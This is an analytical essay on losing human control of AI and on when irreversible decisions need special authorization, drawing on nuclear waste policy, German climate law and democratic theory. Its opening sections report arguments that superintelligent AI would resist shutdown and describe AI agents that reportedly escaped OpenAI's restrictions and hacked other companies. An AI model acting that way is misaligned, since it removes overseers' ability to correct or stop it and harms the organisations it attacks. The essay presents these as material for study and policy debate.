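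In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, argue that AI progress won't stop at the human level. They think superintelligent AI would very probably pursue goals, and that with present methods those goals would very probably be the wrong ones. Almost any goal is harder to achieve after being switched off, so such a system would have a reason to prevent shutdown even if it didn't fear it. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

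There is now some evidence of AI systems escaping their developers' restrictions. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a one-year update to the book of the same name, describe AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet and began hacking other companies in July. Yudkowsky and So8res (Nate Soares) wrote the book, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they are not neutral. By their own account, groups of these agents were also wiped out and started again several times. The incidents are good evidence that agents can do things their developers never intended, but much weaker evidence that an agent could stop people from shutting it down.

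Several arguments suggest, however, that people could keep control of AI systems. Developers can train systems to accept correction, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. A system might have no aims beyond finishing its current task. It also needs chips, electricity and money, which people control, at least until they hand those over too. People can also use some AI systems to watch others. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed keeping well-behaved systems ahead of badly behaved ones in this way, though according to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he doesn't think the present path will achieve it. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) takes the risks seriously but calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

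Numerical estimates don't settle the matter. *The Problem* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in AI, as saying he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. It also quotes him as saying he actually thinks the existential risk is above 50%. The two statements may not cover the same period or outcome, but such a wide range from one expert suggests that nobody has much data.

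The two sides disagree most about whether a system that allows shutdown in tests will still allow it when it is far more capable and could prevent it. Developers can practise shutting down weaker systems, but this may not show how a stronger one would behave.

### Giving control away

People could also lose control without any resistance from AI, by delegating more and more. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, measure this with what they call control mass:

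control mass = decisions per day × average impact × reach × φ

Reach is the number of places where each decision takes effect. φ (phi) is the share of decisions that take effect without anyone outside having a real chance to reverse them.

Suppose an AI system in a company makes 10,000 decisions a day, each with an impact of 1 and a reach of 1, and 2% of them escape real review. Its control mass is the product of these numbers, 200. A committee of managers makes ten final decisions a day with an impact of 50 each, so its control mass is 500. If the company then cuts its reviewers until 6% of the AI system's decisions escape review, the system's control mass rises to 600, more than the committee's, even though nobody decided to put the system in charge.

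Small risks also add up. If each unreviewed decision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, making 200 of these decisions a day gives about a 7% chance of at least one loss in a year, and making 600 a day gives about a 20% chance.

Shu and Wei therefore want to bar AI systems from making decisions that are very costly to reverse, directly controlling critical resources such as weapons or large computing clusters, and expanding their own powers without outside approval. They offer a theorem that human institutions stay in control while these limits hold, but it adds little, since a system barred from all three could hardly be in control. Their account of how the limits fail is more useful. Reviewers cost money and slow things down, so competing organizations have a constant reason to employ fewer of them.

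### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late 2026 AI executives argued in public about whether people should give up some decisions deliberately. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace humans as the main force behind society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. On 18 November OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

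Some people think handing control to an AI would be good. Teslo (2026) criticizes the idea in *Handing over humanity* and quotes the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it shared the right goals, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that it was aligned.

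Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent AI (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). She writes that supporters of this view think people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and that the same should apply wherever AI demonstrably does better. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

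Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports that he thinks the case against autocracy applies equally to rule by AI. But he separated governing from doing particular tasks. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills 2026) reports that he considers it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish.

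The Straits Times noted that the reply did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, several of which Mills had cited. In February he said that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases. In a 2024 essay he suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources.

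Amodei's February remark is compatible with his denial if he meant decisions like those a driver or doctor makes. Distributing an economy's resources is much closer to governing, but he offered it as one possible future. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer from that record that Amodei supports a handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Amodei's statement is good evidence of his declared position, but it can't show what his staff believe, which was the main subject of the Axios report.

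OpenAI set out its own position on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on those limits and need safeguards before each increase. Amodei had already accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, both sell AI that does people's work and have reason to reassure a worried public.

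Mowshowitz thinks no company has a workable alternative to a handover. Not building superintelligence is the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad. His argument is strongest against plans that promise human control but don't explain how people would keep it while competitors delegate more.

Amodei's condition that AI stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" would let voters revise a handover, but they might not be able to reverse its consequences. For example, they could lawfully take air traffic control back from an AI system and find that no human controllers were left. Alexander's proposal would be harder to undo, because once the AI chooses humanity's direction, people may not even be able to revise the decision.

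### Where the windows close

Up to the third step, a developer acting alone can reverse most of what it has done. After that, different kinds of irreversibility set in at different points. Informational irreversibility sets in soon after the weights go online, or earlier if someone steals the file or a dangerous discovery gets out. Technological lock-in sets in gradually as organizations lose the people who could do the work, and training new people can reverse it. Political entrenchment may remain reversible until AI systems enforce their holder's authority and no person in the chain of command can refuse.

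A system that resisted being switched off could end the chance to undo its deployment while still in internal use, when the developer may be the only one who knows it exists. Internal use is less visible to the public than any other step except training, and most legal powers to withdraw a model do not yet apply at that stage.

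## Why irreversible decisions are said to need special authorization

A company that starts using a powerful model internally doesn't need a vote from anyone. Some people think it should, and that even an ordinary parliamentary majority is too little when nobody can undo the result. The main argument for this view is older than today's AI, and its classic example is nuclear power. It has four steps:

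1. People who lose a vote have a good reason to accept the result if they may win a later vote and change course.
2. An irreversible decision takes that chance away.
3. People who lose a vote on an irreversible decision therefore lack this reason to accept it.
4. So such a decision needs more than an ordinary majority.

Suppose a parliament raises income tax by 51 votes to 49. The losers can campaign to lower it again and may succeed within a few years. If the same 51 members approve a nuclear reactor, the losers could win every later election and still have to guard its waste for thousands of years. Parliament could revise the decision by withdrawing the reactor's licence, but the argument for special authorization is about the consequences, which would remain.

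### Why losers accept a vote

In *The Limits of Legitimation*, the sociologist Vobruba (2006) asks when an outvoted minority will accept a decision instead of breaking away. He expects the minority to accept more readily if its interests are not much stronger than the majority's, its members do not all live in one territory, and it can expect the decision to be reversible, since it may one day become the majority.

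Vobruba was writing about the European Union, where people who lose a European vote may be the majority in their own country. He found it almost absurd that politicians there treated a vote against further integration as provisional but a vote in favour as final. Danish voters, for example, rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and approved it, with some exemptions, in 1993. If each vote had an independent 40% chance of producing a yes, the chance of at least one yes in three votes would be 78%. Any approval process for an irreversible step has this problem if the applicant can reapply after each refusal.

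He recommended qualified majorities for basic questions of integration, together with a right to leave. The EU has had a formal exit procedure since 2009, and Britain used it to leave in 2020. But no country could leave a world in which somebody had lost control of a superintelligence, so qualified majorities are the only one of his two remedies available for civilization-scale decisions.

Vobruba's claim is a prediction about behaviour, which he does not test systematically, while the first premise is about what losers have good reason to accept. The two can differ, because a minority may put up with an unfair decision if it is too weak to resist, or secede from a fair arrangement if it is strong enough.

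### The West German debate

Vobruba drew on a West German debate of the 1980s. Large crowds had protested against nuclear power stations since the 1970s, and in November 1983 the Bundestag voted 286 to 226 to go ahead with stationing new American nuclear missiles. The following year the political scientists Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe published a collection of essays, *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the limits of majority democracy").

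In his own essay, Offe asked whether majority decisions create political legitimacy. According to Chaloupek's (2004) review of Offe's *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, Offe held that majorities can decide legitimately only within a secure framework that they can't change. He wanted to modify or supplement majority rule, for instance through federal procedures and more proportional representation, to bring it closer to its own ideals. He also thought majority rule works only among citizens who feel they share a common fate.

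Offe used nuclear waste as an example of irreversibility. *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (Andrae, 2017) quotes him as writing that the waste will determine the living conditions of future generations for thousands of years, "literally as a fact of nature". Offe considered military and arms decisions similar.

In *Die Mehrheitsregel*, a chapter on the limits of majority rule, the philosopher Norberto Bobbio (1984) points out that democracies don't make every collective decision by majority, and that majority rule is not exclusive to democracies. Aristotle had already noticed that aristocracies and oligarchies use it too. If Bobbio is right, requiring something other than a simple majority for some decisions isn't undemocratic in itself.

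*Technische Eingriffe in die Natur als Problem der politischen Ethik*, a chapter by the philosopher Robert Spaemann first published in 1979, discusses nuclear fission and genetic manipulation (Spaemann, 1984). Spaemann starts from the general moral question of which side effects people may impose on others, and considers how far the state is responsible for them. The moral question also covers people who never had a vote, such as foreigners and later generations.

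In his political theory dissertation, Andrae counts later generations among the people whose consent matters, and imagines a vote among everyone alive and everyone yet to be born. He argues that majority rule is legitimate over time only if a minority that becomes the majority can change the law. He then examines the claims that political decisions tend to be better when their consequences have to be reversible, and that majority decisions with reversible consequences have a higher democratic quality.

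So Andrae makes a decision's legitimacy depend on whether people can revise it, while the reversibility of its consequences affects only its democratic quality. On his account, approving the reactor would be democratically worse than raising the tax, but it wouldn't follow that the approval was illegitimate or needed a supermajority.

He also suggests that politicians might want irreversible results because a lasting legacy brings fame. He sees little danger in monuments, which a later government can demolish, but more in reforms that affect many parts of society at once.

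Amery's book on how legislation relates to its past and future makes the same distinction, treating revisability and reversibility in separate parts. Amery describes democracy as the rule of "the shifting, current majority", and so of whoever is alive at the time. Laws that later majorities can't fully amend create a conflict between the democratic claims of different generations.

### Other reasons to obey a majority

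The third premise removes only one reason for accepting defeat, and some of the others are centuries old. The legal scholar Zippelius, in his contribution to Zippelius, Lohmar and Strübel (1987, *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*), considers three defences of majority rule: that many people judge better than few, that citizens have consented to the system, and that nobody's conscience ranks above anyone else's.

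The defence of majority rule from good judgement depends partly on decisions being reversible. Zippelius hopes that open debate and trial and error will produce reasonable results in the long run, and he describes the decisions in that process as revisable. He doesn't believe that a thin majority is wiser than the minority it beats. Trial and error works only if people can survive and correct their errors, so this defence is weakest for a single irreversible choice.

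The defence from equality doesn't have this problem. If 51 people want a reactor and 49 don't, letting the 49 prevail overrides more people than letting the 51 prevail, whether the waste lasts ten years or ten thousand. The defence from consent also holds, since people can agree to a system without agreeing to each of its decisions. But Zippelius adds that such consent requires the freedom to emigrate, which would be no help if the decision affected the whole planet.

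Winning other votes can also compensate losers. Suppose 101 people vote on a series of unrelated questions, and each person is equally likely to take either side of any question. Each person will be on the winning side about 54% of the time. Someone who loses on the reactor may win on schools and pensions, and can reasonably regard the whole series as fair. This reply fails if the decision ends the series, for example by causing human extinction or creating a regime that nobody could remove. It also fails for a permanent minority that loses every vote.

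Zippelius rejects some protesters' claim that majority rule covers only normal matters and not questions of survival. He thinks a society most needs a binding procedure for such questions, because people are more likely to fight a civil war over them. If the majority didn't decide them, he argues, a minority that believes it knows better would. His argument is strong against a right to disobey the majority, but weaker against a supermajority rule, which is also a binding procedure that people can agree on beforehand.

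His question of who decides also applies to what counts as irreversible. Sunstein showed that any act is irreversible under some description, so opponents of a motorway could claim that it needs a supermajority because it would destroy a unique view. If a simple majority could rule on such claims, it could avoid the higher threshold whenever it liked.

Zippelius does set one limit on majorities. They may not abolish every person's continuing and equal right to take part, because their own authority rests on it. This gives a second reason for part of the argument's conclusion, and it does not rely on the losers' hope of winning later. The limit would prohibit permanently entrenching a ruler, however large the majority, but not building a reactor.

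### Wars and executions

Andrae calls wars the extreme case of irreversibility because nobody can bring back the dead. Yet governments often start them by executive order or with a simple majority. In March 2003 the British House of Commons supported the invasion of Iraq by 412 votes to 149, and a simple majority would have been enough.

In Germany, too, the Bundestag can send soldiers abroad by an ordinary majority, but it needs two-thirds of the votes cast to declare that the country itself is under attack. That declaration can postpone elections. The higher threshold therefore applies to the step that could reduce the losing side's chance of winning a later vote, not to every step that could lead to deaths.

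Some legal systems require special authorization when the direct aim is death. In most American states with the death penalty, all twelve jurors must agree before a court can impose it, though Florida has accepted eight since 2023. A single judge usually sets a prison term, which a later court can shorten.

Current practice is weak evidence against the argument, because governments may be wrong to go to war so easily, and a country under attack can't wait for a referendum. But if irreversibility alone calls for special authorization, much more than technology policy would have to change, including road building, since every large road scheme can be expected to lead to some deaths.

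### What a higher threshold does

Even if an ordinary majority is not enough to authorize an irreversible decision, it doesn't follow that a larger one is. With 90 million voters, a simple majority could impose one on almost 45 million people, and a two-thirds majority on 30 million, who could not reverse it either. Taken literally, the argument implies that the decision must be unanimous, which would let any one person block any such decision.

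A better reason for a supermajority is that broad support is less likely to fall below half later. Suppose support for a decision drifts up or down over a generation by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A decision that began with 51% support then has about a 46% chance of falling below half, compared with about 4% for one that began with 67%. On this reasoning, the aim is to avoid binding a later majority to a decision it opposes, and it doesn't matter much whether that majority includes the people who lost the original vote.

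A higher threshold also prevents good decisions. The table gives the chance that 101 voters approve a proposal when each has a 55% chance of judging it correctly, independently of the others.

| Rule | Chance of approving a good proposal | Chance of approving a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (51 votes) | 84% | 16% |
| Two-thirds (68 votes) | Under 1% | Under 1 in 100,000 |

The two-thirds rule nearly eliminates the risk of approving a bad proposal, but it makes rejecting a good one nearly certain. That may be worthwhile if a bad approval is irreversible and a good proposal can still be approved later, as in Arrow and Fisher's redwood forest example. If waiting causes permanent losses, both errors are partly irreversible.

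In *Counting the Many* (2014), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects that supermajority rules give extra weight to those who prefer the status quo. The status quo may be leading to irreversible harm. If cutting emissions took a two-thirds vote, just over a third of legislators could block the cuts while ice sheets melted. *Democratic majority principle in trouble?* describes the philosopher Hans Jonas's worry in 1979 that majorities might not impose on themselves the measures that a threatening future requires. A supermajority rule would make those measures even harder to pass.

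For AI, the effect of a supermajority rule depends on what happens if nobody votes. An American company can train a more capable model without approval from Congress. But if a president asked the Senate to approve a treaty limiting such models, 34 of the 100 senators could block it. The existing supermajority rule therefore protects development, while a rule requiring two-thirds of legislators to approve the next model would hinder it. Anyone who wants special authorization has to say which step needs it and justify that choice separately.

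### Setting limits in advance

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court responded to irreversibility without raising any voting threshold. In March 2021 it ruled on the country's 2019 climate law, which parliament had passed in the ordinary way. The law set emission limits up to 2030 but included too few rules for the years after. Government advisers had estimated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and still do its share, less than ten years' worth at the 2019 rate. The judges found that the law let people use up most of this budget by 2030. Because almost everything people do still causes emissions, later governments might then have had to restrict people's freedom drastically.

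The court therefore gave parliament until the end of 2022 to plan the reductions for the years after 2030. Parliament acted within months, moving the target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 a new majority loosened the rules for meeting the targets, so the plan could still be revised even though the emissions could not be undone. Some of the people who brought the case had been too young to vote for the parliament that passed the law, so the court was protecting people who had no say as well as people who had been outvoted. Whether judges should correct parliaments in this way is disputed, and Kammeringer's *Between Climate Cases and Legitimacy* discusses the legitimacy of such rulings.

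Economists have worked out when a limit set in advance would help. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models an activity, such as burning fossil fuel, that brings benefits now and adds to a stock. Once the stock passes a tipping point, a catastrophe that ends all benefits can happen at any time. The tipping point is either at zero, so that society has already passed it, or at a higher level, and nobody can tell which until the stock reaches the higher level. But as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster makes it less likely that society has already passed the tipping point. The initial probability that it has is q.

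A constitution can't list the right level of activity for every possible stock, so it leaves the choice to successive officials. In the model, each new official ignores what could be learned from earlier survival and starts again from a fixed belief p. If p is higher than q, officials are too pessimistic and, surprisingly, also act too boldly. They think doom may be coming whatever they do, so they care less about the future and take more now. Someone who believes that superintelligence is inevitable could reason the same way.

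A temporary cap on early activity then makes society better off. Guillouet and Martimort's formula for the best level is:

best early level = level officials would choose + (p − q)/(1 − p) × M

M measures how the extra value of believing that the tipping point still lies ahead changes as the stock begins to grow. Guillouet and Martimort prove that M is negative if the higher tipping point is near enough or far enough away. Suppose officials would choose a level of 8, M is −2, p is 50% and q is 20%. The best level is then 8 − 0.6 × 2 = 6.8, so the constitution should set a cap. If p were 10% instead, the best level would be about 8.2, and the constitution should set a minimum.

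This gives precaution a precise but narrow justification. It applies only if the people who write the cap know that later officials will misjudge the danger, and in which direction. The cap in the proof lasts only for an instant at the start. Guillouet and Martimort add that an independent agency with a long memory would have less need for such blunt limits. The model does not require a supermajority to adopt the cap, though a bare majority could presumably repeal it as easily as adopt it.

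### Approving superintelligence

No electorate has voted on whether anyone should build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

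Failing either condition is enough to block development. Scientists might agree that a system is safe when most people don't want it, or the public might be enthusiastic when researchers are divided. The signatories didn't say how to measure either condition, and most people worldwide could be in favour while majorities in many countries were against.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes that the public decide through a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments. In an earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she noted that technology leaders keep saying that "we" must decide AI's future, and offered a plan for including the public.

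An assembly of 1,000 people drawn at random from the whole world would have about 178 members from India and 42 from the United States. If 55% of humanity opposed a launch, a majority of the assembly would oppose it more than 99% of the time, before any discussion. This form of special authorization differs from a supermajority rule because it widens the group that decides without raising the share of votes needed.

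*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests that such an assembly could meet before an emergency to set the bounds within which officials may act, because there may be no time to deliberate once the emergency starts. The assembly could also review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. For an irreversible decision, setting the bounds beforehand matters much more, since punishing officials after a review can't restore what they destroyed.

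An assembly that meets once and disbands also leaves the losing side without an organization to keep making its case. People need such organizations if they accept defeat because they may win later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes the research focus on randomly chosen assemblies and recommends studying lasting democratic publics instead.

Others want a ban rather than an approval procedure. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

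### The case against special approval

An approval rule restrains only the laboratories that obey it. If four laboratories wait for the world's consent and a fifth doesn't, the rule only changes who builds the system first. The rule would therefore need enforcement, for example through control of the advanced chips required for training, and governments would have to agree on that enforcement before any assembly could decide how fast development goes.

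There may also be no single decision to vote on. Much of the handover that worries people could happen through thousands of purchases and staffing decisions, none of which looks irreversible. An authority that waited for the decisive step might never see one. Reviewing every step would give it enormous power, which is dangerous because a body able to forbid a technology everywhere would be hard to remove. Delay would also lead to more deaths if the technology would save lives, as Bostrom argues.

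Some critics distrust the whole idea of democratic control over AI. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* attacks an OpenAI policy report, counting 13 uses of "democratic" and 18 of "we". The group, which campaigns against government spending, cites Alexis de Tocqueville's warning about a mild despotism whose subjects believe they are obeying only themselves. Landemore is also dissatisfied with this "we", but she wants to give it a real procedure, while the Alliance suspects that administrators would end up controlling any such procedure.

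These objections count more against particular designs than against asking for permission. The usual argument is about whether to require a simple majority or a larger one, but for superintelligence there is currently no vote. Someone who thinks a simple majority is enough for reactors and wars can still object when a company's managers make a comparable decision for everyone. Defenders of the companies can reply that legislatures could forbid the work and have chosen not to, and that nobody voted on the printing press either. That reply is fair for a legislature's own citizens, but people in other countries never elected that legislature.

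### Irreversibility or the size of the risk

These proposals have different grounds, and one way to distinguish them is to ask whether the case for each would still hold if people could undo the harm.

| Proposal | Main ground | Would the case survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Vobruba's qualified majorities | Losers can't change course later | No |
| The German climate order | Today's emissions use up later people's freedom | No |
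| Guillouet and Martimort's cap | A final catastrophe, and officials who misjudge it | No |
| Scientific consensus on superintelligence | Size of the risk | Mostly |
| Public buy-in for superintelligence | It affects everyone | Yes |
| Landemore's assembly | Size of the risk, and nobody represents humanity | Yes |
| Miotti's ban | Size of the risk, and a closing reversal window | Partly |

The Statement on Superintelligence lists concerns from economic obsolescence to loss of control and human extinction, which differ in how reversible they are. A government could compensate workers who lost their jobs, but nobody could reverse extinction. The signatories rely on irreversibility for the worst outcomes, but they don't use the word "irreversible" or make it a separate reason.

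Neither the size of a decision nor its irreversibility is usually enough on its own to make people demand special approval. Parliaments change taxes and pensions for tens of millions of people by simple majority, and the losers try again at the next election. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but nobody proposes that a world assembly vote before a company releases a weak model.

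## Whether partial reversibility weakens the case for special authorization

Vobruba recommended qualified majorities partly because people who lose an irreversible vote can't change course later. But most large decisions are partly reversible. If special authorization is justified because later people can't undo a decision, it should be less necessary when they can undo part of it.

### A sliding scale or a threshold

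On one version of this argument, the approval a decision needs falls gradually as its reversibility rises. In 1969 the US National Academy of Sciences advised Congress to count reversibility as a major benefit of a technology and irreversibility as a major cost. Kornwachs wants to add reversibility to the values, such as safety, health and prosperity, that German engineers use to assess technologies. Both proposals concern how good a project is. The sliding-scale version extends the idea to who has to agree to it. Suppose r is the share of the possible harm that people could undo. A legislature could then set the majority it needs at

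required majority = 75% − 25% × r

A wholly irreversible project would need three-quarters of the votes, a half-reversible one 62.5%, and a fully reversible one a bare majority.

On the other version, a decision needs special authorization if its reversibility falls below some level, and ordinary approval otherwise. In the worked example about waiting, deploying at once was better if people could undo more than five-sixths of the loss. But that threshold determined when to act, and there is no reason the threshold for special authorization should be the same.

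A legislature might nevertheless adopt five-sixths as the threshold and require a two-thirds vote for less reversible projects. A project that engineers consider 82% reversible would then need 67 votes in 100, while one they consider 84% reversible would need 51. Sponsors would have a strong motive to raise a project's rating by those two points. On the sliding scale, the same two points lower the required majority only from 54.5% to 54%.

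The sliding scale requires measuring r more finely than anyone can. The jet's steering assistance scored 1 out of 10 for a pilot in the air and 7 for engineers in a hangar. With a threshold, people need only judge which side of a line a decision falls on, and they can often agree on that without agreeing on a number. The sliding scale follows the argument more closely, but a legislature would find the threshold easier to apply.

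### Options that nobody uses

The ability to undo a decision helps later people only if someone notices the harm and is able and willing to act while reversal is still possible. Suppose engineers could undo 80% of a project's harm. If there is a 50% chance that anyone notices in time, and a 50% chance that the responsible officials then act, the expected recovery is only 20% of the loss. Judge Breyer's point about officials who won't tear down what they have built suggests that the chance of officials acting may be lower than 50%.

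Companies face the same problem with projects they approve in stages. Tewari cites Adner and Levinthal, who warned in 2004 that a sequence of decisions is not always a real option. The company also needs a credible right to stop, a limit on its losses and a meaningful choice to make later.

Someone who favours ordinary authority can accept this objection and lower their estimate of reversibility from 80% to 20%, since the objection doesn't show that reversibility is irrelevant. Governments can also raise the estimate by naming the person who decides on reversal, setting money aside for it and practising it while the project is small. Changing the default may help most. If a permit expires after ten years unless the legislature renews it, the project ends when officials do nothing, whereas under a permanent permit it continues. However, letting a permit expire changes only the decision, and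 somebody still has to clean up the site.

### Permanent parts and small steps

A decision can be highly reversible on average and still cause one serious permanent loss. Suppose people could later remove a dam and restore 95% of the valley, but the flooding would wipe out a fish that lives nowhere else. Restoring the valley would not address objections based on the loss of the fish.

When only part of a project is permanent, special authorization could be required for that part alone. For a dam, an ordinary majority could approve the surveys, the access road and even the wall, and the higher requirement would apply before anyone closed the gates and flooded the land. This works only if people can separate the permanent part from the rest. A nuclear reactor can't run without producing waste, so approving its operation means approving the waste too. The permanent part must also be serious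 enough to justify the higher requirement, because every project has some permanent effect.

A series of reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. Suppose a country has 1,000 specialists who can read medical scans without AI, and hospitals cut the number by a fifth every year. Any one cut is easy to reverse, since the remaining specialists can train others. But after ten years 107 are left, after twenty years 12, and after thirty years one. None of the thirty cuts stands out as the one that needed special approval, and, as in Collingridge's dilemma, the harm may become clear only when it is hard to correct.

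An authority could respond by limiting the total. If it set a floor of 200 specialists, hospitals could make the first seven cuts as they liked, but the eighth, from 210 to 168, would need special authorization. The exact floor is arbitrary, and 150 might do as well, but either number would prevent the loss. The court that ruled on Germany's climate law reasoned similarly about a total emissions budget. But a hospital doesn't know how many specialists the others are dismissing, so a public body would have to start collecting the figures long before any sign of trouble.

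### Harm before and after a reversal

Cleaning a poisoned river does not undo the harm to people who already drank from it. If some of them died, the decision that led to the poisoning was irreversible *for them*, in Pols and Romijn's sense.

Majorities often impose temporary losses, though. A government that raises a tax and repeals it four years later seldom gives the money back, and hardly anyone concludes that taxes need a supermajority. This is a good reply where the interim harm is a loss of money or convenience, but a weak one where people die. Those deaths are a permanent part of the outcome, so the clean-up should not count for much in deciding who must approve the project.

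Reversal can also hurt people who have come to depend on a technology. OpenAI's users protested when it withdrew GPT-4o, though they had mostly lost only a habit. Patients whose implants need the manufacturer's software could die if the company switched it off. Such people can reasonably claim that nobody should take the technology away without proper authority.

Users of a technology have a good claim to a hearing, notice and sometimes compensation when it is withdrawn. But a rule that made reversal harder than adoption would remove most of the benefit of partial reversibility. If 51 legislators out of 100 can adopt a technology and 67 must agree to abandon it, then 34 supporters can keep it indefinitely. An ordinary majority should normally be enough for a reversal, except where the reversal itself would permanently destroy something, such as the last factory able to make a drug. Governments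 can also make a later withdrawal fairer by telling users at the start that it may happen.

### Getting buried waste back

Several of these replies ask people to prepare for a reversal long before anyone wants one. Governments have tried this most seriously with high-level nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Most countries with a plan for this waste intend to bury it hundreds of metres down in stable rock, where it should stay isolated even without monitoring. Finland became the first country to license such a repository for operation on 22 October 2026, according to *Finlande : l'autorisation d'exploiter le stockage géologique profond, une première mondiale* (2026) by Andra, the French radioactive waste agency.

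Specialists call a nuclear waste repository programme reversible if people can go back on earlier decisions, and call the waste retrievable if people can get it out again. This is close to the difference between a revisable decision and a reversible consequence. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed a six-level retrievability scale as a tool for public discussion and tested it in several countries.

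| Level | Where the waste is | What getting it back takes | What keeps people safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a store, before disposal | Lifting out packages that the designers meant to be movable | The packages, and staff who guard and run the store |
| 2 | In an open underground cell | Reversing the steps that put it there | The rock, the cell and the packages, with staff still in charge |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Preparing the tunnels and opening the seal | The same barriers and the seal, while staff maintain the tunnels |
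| 4 | In a sealed zone of the repository | Digging out the filled tunnels | Barriers that need no maintenance, plus guards and records |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Digging new access from the surface and building new facilities there | The rock and all the seals, with oversight for as long as it lasts |
| 6 | In decaying packages, in the distant future | Mining it | The rock, the remaining barriers and the lower radioactivity |

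Moving up this scale makes retrieval harder and more expensive, though never strictly impossible, and in exchange people depend less on guards and maintenance. Keeping a repository at level 2 for centuries would require a working government throughout. CoRWM, the committee that advises the British government on radioactive waste, therefore recommended disposal as soon as practicable, consistent with public confidence.

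Waste does not suddenly become irretrievable at any level of the scale, which seems to support the sliding-scale version. A threshold is also possible, because somebody has to order each move from one level to the next, through the closure of the repository, and a law can require a particular kind of approval for each order.

Between 1967 and 1978, workers put about 126,000 containers of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste into the Asse salt mine in Germany, with no plan to retrieve them. Groundwater leaked in, and in 2013 parliament passed a law to have the waste removed. The operator planned to start in 2033 at the earliest, two decades after the law, even though the government was willing and able to pay.

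### Reversibility in French law

France has made reversibility a legal requirement. A 1991 law ordered research into what to do with the waste. In 2006 parliament made deep disposal the reference solution and established the principle of reversibility, according to the record of a 2025 hearing at the Assemblée nationale. Under the 2006 rules, the government could authorize a repository only after parliament passed another law.

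Parliament passed that further law in July 2016. The text that the Assemblée nationale adopted defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating a repository in stages or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. The builders must therefore proceed gradually, keep the design adaptable and operate the site flexibly. Waste packages must also remain retrievable for at least a hundred years.

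The 2016 law also lets the government authorize a repository by decree, as Amblard and Salmon (2026) explain in *L’évaluation de la demande d’autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*, a report for parliament's technology assessment office. Parliament must legislate again after a pilot phase, and only parliament can authorize final closure. Raison (2016), reporting to a Senate committee, presented the bill as the legislative authorization that the repository project needed to continue. The same bill thus gave the project its go-ahead, defined reversibility and moved parliament's next vote from before construction to some years after the first waste arrives.

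Andra's Cigéo project would put about 83,000 cubic metres of waste in a layer of clay 500 metres below the area around Bure, in eastern France. Andra applied for authorization in January 2023. The nuclear safety authority gave its opinion in late 2025, and a public inquiry between May and July 2026 drew 3,166 contributions, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). The inquiry's commissioners supported the project but wanted parliament to have more control over the pilot phase and the regular reviews of reversibility, as Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026) reports.

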